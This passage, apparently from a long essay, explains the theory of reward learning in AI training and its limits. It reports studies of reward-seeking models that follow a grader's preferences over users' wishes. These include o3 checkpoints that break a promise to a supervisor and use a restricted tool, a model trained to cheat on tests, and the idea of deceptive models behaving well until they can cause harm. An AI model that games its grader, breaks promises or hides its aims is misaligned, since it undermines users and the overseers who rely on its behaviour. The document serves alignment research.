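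These results for gradient methods rely on the fact that, in the linear setting, all the points where training can settle have the same value. Nobody has shown this for neural networks. The assumptions also require the features of all possible responses to a prompt to be linearly independent, which limits each prompt to d responses, where d is the number of features. A language model with 4,000 features has far more than 4,000 possible responses.

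### Which rewards are learnable at all

A linear reward has only d weights to learn. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) examines what makes a class of rewards learnable in general. In this setting, each response is either acceptable or not. For every training prompt, the learner sees k responses from the reference policy, all correctly labeled. For a new prompt, it must pick an acceptable response from k fresh samples. The reference policy must produce acceptable responses at some minimum rate. If the rate is 10%, 46 samples include at least one acceptable response 99% of the time.

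Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of reward functions is learnable if and only if a number called its alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the size of the largest set of response pairs, each with its prompt, that the class *shatters*. A class shatters a set of pairs if, however we choose one response from each pair, some function in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others.

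Suppose acceptability depends only on length, and the class contains every rule of the form "at most L words". Some rule accepts a 50-word answer and rejects a 200-word one, but no rule does the reverse, so the class can't shatter any pair and its dimension is zero. The learner needs no data because it can pick the shortest sample, which is acceptable whenever any sample is.

Now add every rule of the form "at least L words". The class can shatter one pair, but not two.

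| Accepted from pair 1 (50 or 200 words) | Accepted from pair 2 (80 or 300 words) | A rule that does this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 80 | At most 100 words |
| 200 | 300 | At least 150 words |
| 50 | 300 | None |
| 200 | 80 | None |

The dimension is therefore 1. If every topic can have its own rule, the dimension equals the number of topics, because the class shatters a set with one pair from each topic. With 1,000 equally common topics and 500 training prompts, about 61% of the topics never appear in training. The learner has to guess whether people want short or long answers on those topics, so it gets about 30% of new prompts wrong. With unlimited topics the dimension is infinite, and for any amount of data there is a case with an error rate this high.

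When the dimension is finite, the learner can train a comparator to predict which of two responses is acceptable, then use it to run a tournament among the candidates. Shattering d pairs requires a different reward function for each of the 2^d ways of choosing one response from every pair, so a class of N reward functions can shatter at most log₂ N pairs.

The theorem doesn't establish whether human preferences belong to such a class. It also assumes noise-free labels that mark each response as good or bad instead of comparing two responses. Hanneke and colleagues note that this setup exactly matches training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. It matches the work of human annotators less closely.

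### What an average over familiar prompts leaves out

Both theorems assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. If no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in training, average regret grows by at most a factor of w. If a topic goes from 0.1% of prompts to 20%, w is at least 200, so a bound of 0.01 on average regret rises to at least 2. That bound is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because regret then can't exceed 1 anyway. If the topic was missing from training, w is infinite and there is no bound.

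The average reward can also be high even if rare responses do serious harm. Suppose one response in a million is seriously harmful, and the model writes a billion responses a day. That is 1,000 harmful responses a day, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, they lower the average by at most a millionth. Getting a 1/√n bound down to a millionth takes about 10^12 prompts, ignoring constant factors. Testing for the harm directly takes fewer prompts, but developers would still need about three million random prompts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. They could give disasters a reward of minus a million so that they count for more in the average, but the bounds grow with the range of the rewards, so this wouldn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

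Third, the theorems leave out the effects of a long conversation. They treat prompts as independent draws, but in a conversation each response influences the next prompt. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of turns, 63% of 100-turn conversations contain at least one, and the turns that follow may look unlike anything in the training data. The user can change as well. Suppose annotators score a tutor's full solution 1 and a hint 0.8. A policy with zero regret always gives the solution, even if students who get hints can solve the tenth problem alone and students who get solutions can't. A user who has come to rely on the model may also judge its later answers differently, and a theorem that assumes a fixed true reward doesn't count that as a loss.

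Regret bounds apply to a policy at or near the optimum of some objective. Training a neural network stops short of that optimum, and many different networks can earn nearly the same reward. We can't tell from the bounds which of these networks training will produce.

### Equal reward, different aims

Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not favor either one.

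A language model could face the same ambiguity between doing what users want and doing what gets a high score from the grader (whatever scores its responses). Suppose the model has one feature for "the user would approve" and another for "the grader would approve", and the two agree on every training prompt. Training then determines only the sum of their effects. A policy that relies entirely on the first feature gives the same responses on those prompts as one that relies entirely on the second, with the same reward and KL divergence. In Li and colleagues' terms, training never covers the difference between the two features.

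This doesn't contradict any regret bound, because a policy that behaves well on average over a distribution of prompts does so whatever its aims are. Its aims matter on prompts where the features don't occur together, such as when the user wants one thing and the grader rewards another, or when nobody is grading.

### Making the grader and the developer disagree

To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers have to create a conflict between the grader and the developer, because the models behave alike when there is none. If the prompt describes the conflict, a capable model may recognize this as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, change the model's beliefs through training instead. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what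 it believes the grader rewards.

1. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbooks. In these, the grader rewards one coding style, for example list comprehensions, and another party prefers the opposite style, explicit for-loops.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
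3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses list comprehensions.

The other party is either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European Union law. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behavior.

The method needs an opposing party. In early experiments with a single party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want them too, and used them. When the documents put two parties in conflict, the method gave the right answer on short Python tasks for three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership.

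They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more strongly. The gaps changed comparatively little in comparisons that did not involve the grader.

In another test, on honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

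| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken more promises in the second condition than in the first. The late checkpoint broke far fewer, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents contain a lot of discussion of honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets greatly reduced the rate of broken promises.

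The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), examines a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. This version's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

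This is good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

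The grader in the documents is an automated program that scores code, so the experiment is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward model fitted to annotators' choices is also a grader. The closest evidence about that case is earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) used similar documents to teach a model what reward models score highly, and the model then behaved accordingly. But a model can also learn to get high scores from a reward model without any beliefs about it. If the reward model overrates long answers, training will make answers longer whether or not the policy represents a grader.

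### Which traits training makes more common

Whether training moves a model toward reward-seeking depends on how that trait relates to reward across the model's responses. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy applies to any trait of a response. Suppose 1% of responses involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0.9. Under the exponential tilt, their share rises to 7% at β = 0.05 and to more than 99% at β = 0.01. If all responses earned the same reward, the share would stay at 1%.

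Biologists use a similar formula, the Price equation, to split the change in a trait's average under natural selection into two terms. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and the transmission term covers changes between parents and offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to features inside a language model during reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. The researchers froze the part of the network that computes the features, which removes the transmission term, and trained for 20 steps. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers was associated with the direction in which training moved it, though the size and path of the change varied. A trait can change this way without causing the reward, as long as the two occur together.

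Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model in which, given enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant however rare it is at the start.

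A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.1. A shortcut that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.1, and reward-seeking starts at one in a million. After 200 steps in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the shortcut's weight is still 100,000 times larger. If the 200 steps are instead split evenly across 20 environments, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut grows for only 10 steps and reaches a weight of 0.26, while reward-seeking grows for all 200 steps and reaches a weight of 190.

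This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it would also apply to a reward model fitted to annotators' choices. But ordinary preference training uses one reward model for every prompt, so a simple habit such as flattery can raise the reward on nearly all of them. Working out what the grader rewards has a bigger advantage when every task has its own grader, as in large-scale training on code and agentic tasks.

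### What the method was for

Christiano, first author on the 2017 backflip paper, never expected training on human judgments to settle what a model pursues, and he has defended that work on other grounds. He thinks the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train the model on those ratings. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because evaluating consequences is hard and because a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it.

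Christiano thinks researchers should still build the simple version first, because it shows which problems are real and gives them working systems in which to study the harder ones. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need to learn a reward from an expensive overseer. He considers it an open empirical question how likely deceptive models are to emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify 90% confidence over 50%. He also wants more work on failures that are rare compared with the size of the training set, where averages over training prompts offer the least protection.

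The method was not meant to guarantee that the model's aims are good, so it is unfair to fault it for not doing so. But this gives no reason to expect that the aims will be good.

### The argument from pretrained concepts

A more direct reply is that pretraining makes the intended aim easier to learn than one based on the obscure details of a particular grader. A model that has read a great deal of human writing already has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, and uses them in many contexts.

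Suppose that, in the example with two features, the user feature and the grader feature always agree in training, but the user feature's values are three times as large. In a linear model, gradient training from zero weights gives each feature an effect proportional to the square of its size. The user feature therefore gets 90% of the effect, although the model could fit the training data equally well without using it.

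Training can also amplify a strategy's early lead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. Suppose a model serves the user in 20% of its attempts at a task, pleases the grader in 10%, and fails in the rest, and that both kinds of success earn the same reward. The exact tilt would keep the ratio between the two kinds of success at 2 to 1. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, with one adjustable score per strategy, the more common kind gets more reinforcement. By the time failures fall to 1%, the model serves the user in 92% of attempts and pleases the grader in 7%.

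InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in other languages fits this argument. If the same internal feature represents following an instruction in English and in French, English comparisons also cover the French case. In broader evidence from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and risk awareness. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

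The weak point is the assumption that the grader is the obscure concept. Højmark and colleagues argue that it is useful for any capable model to represent its user, developer and grader, and that these representations should become more precise as models improve. They cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The head start from pretraining could therefore shrink during long reinforcement learning runs, especially where the grader's preferences predict reward better than the user's do.

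Benchmark gains can't rule this out either, because a reward-seeking model that recognized a test of honesty would also answer honestly. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of alignment training carried over much less well to new situations if the model had shown more awareness of its graders while it was being trained.
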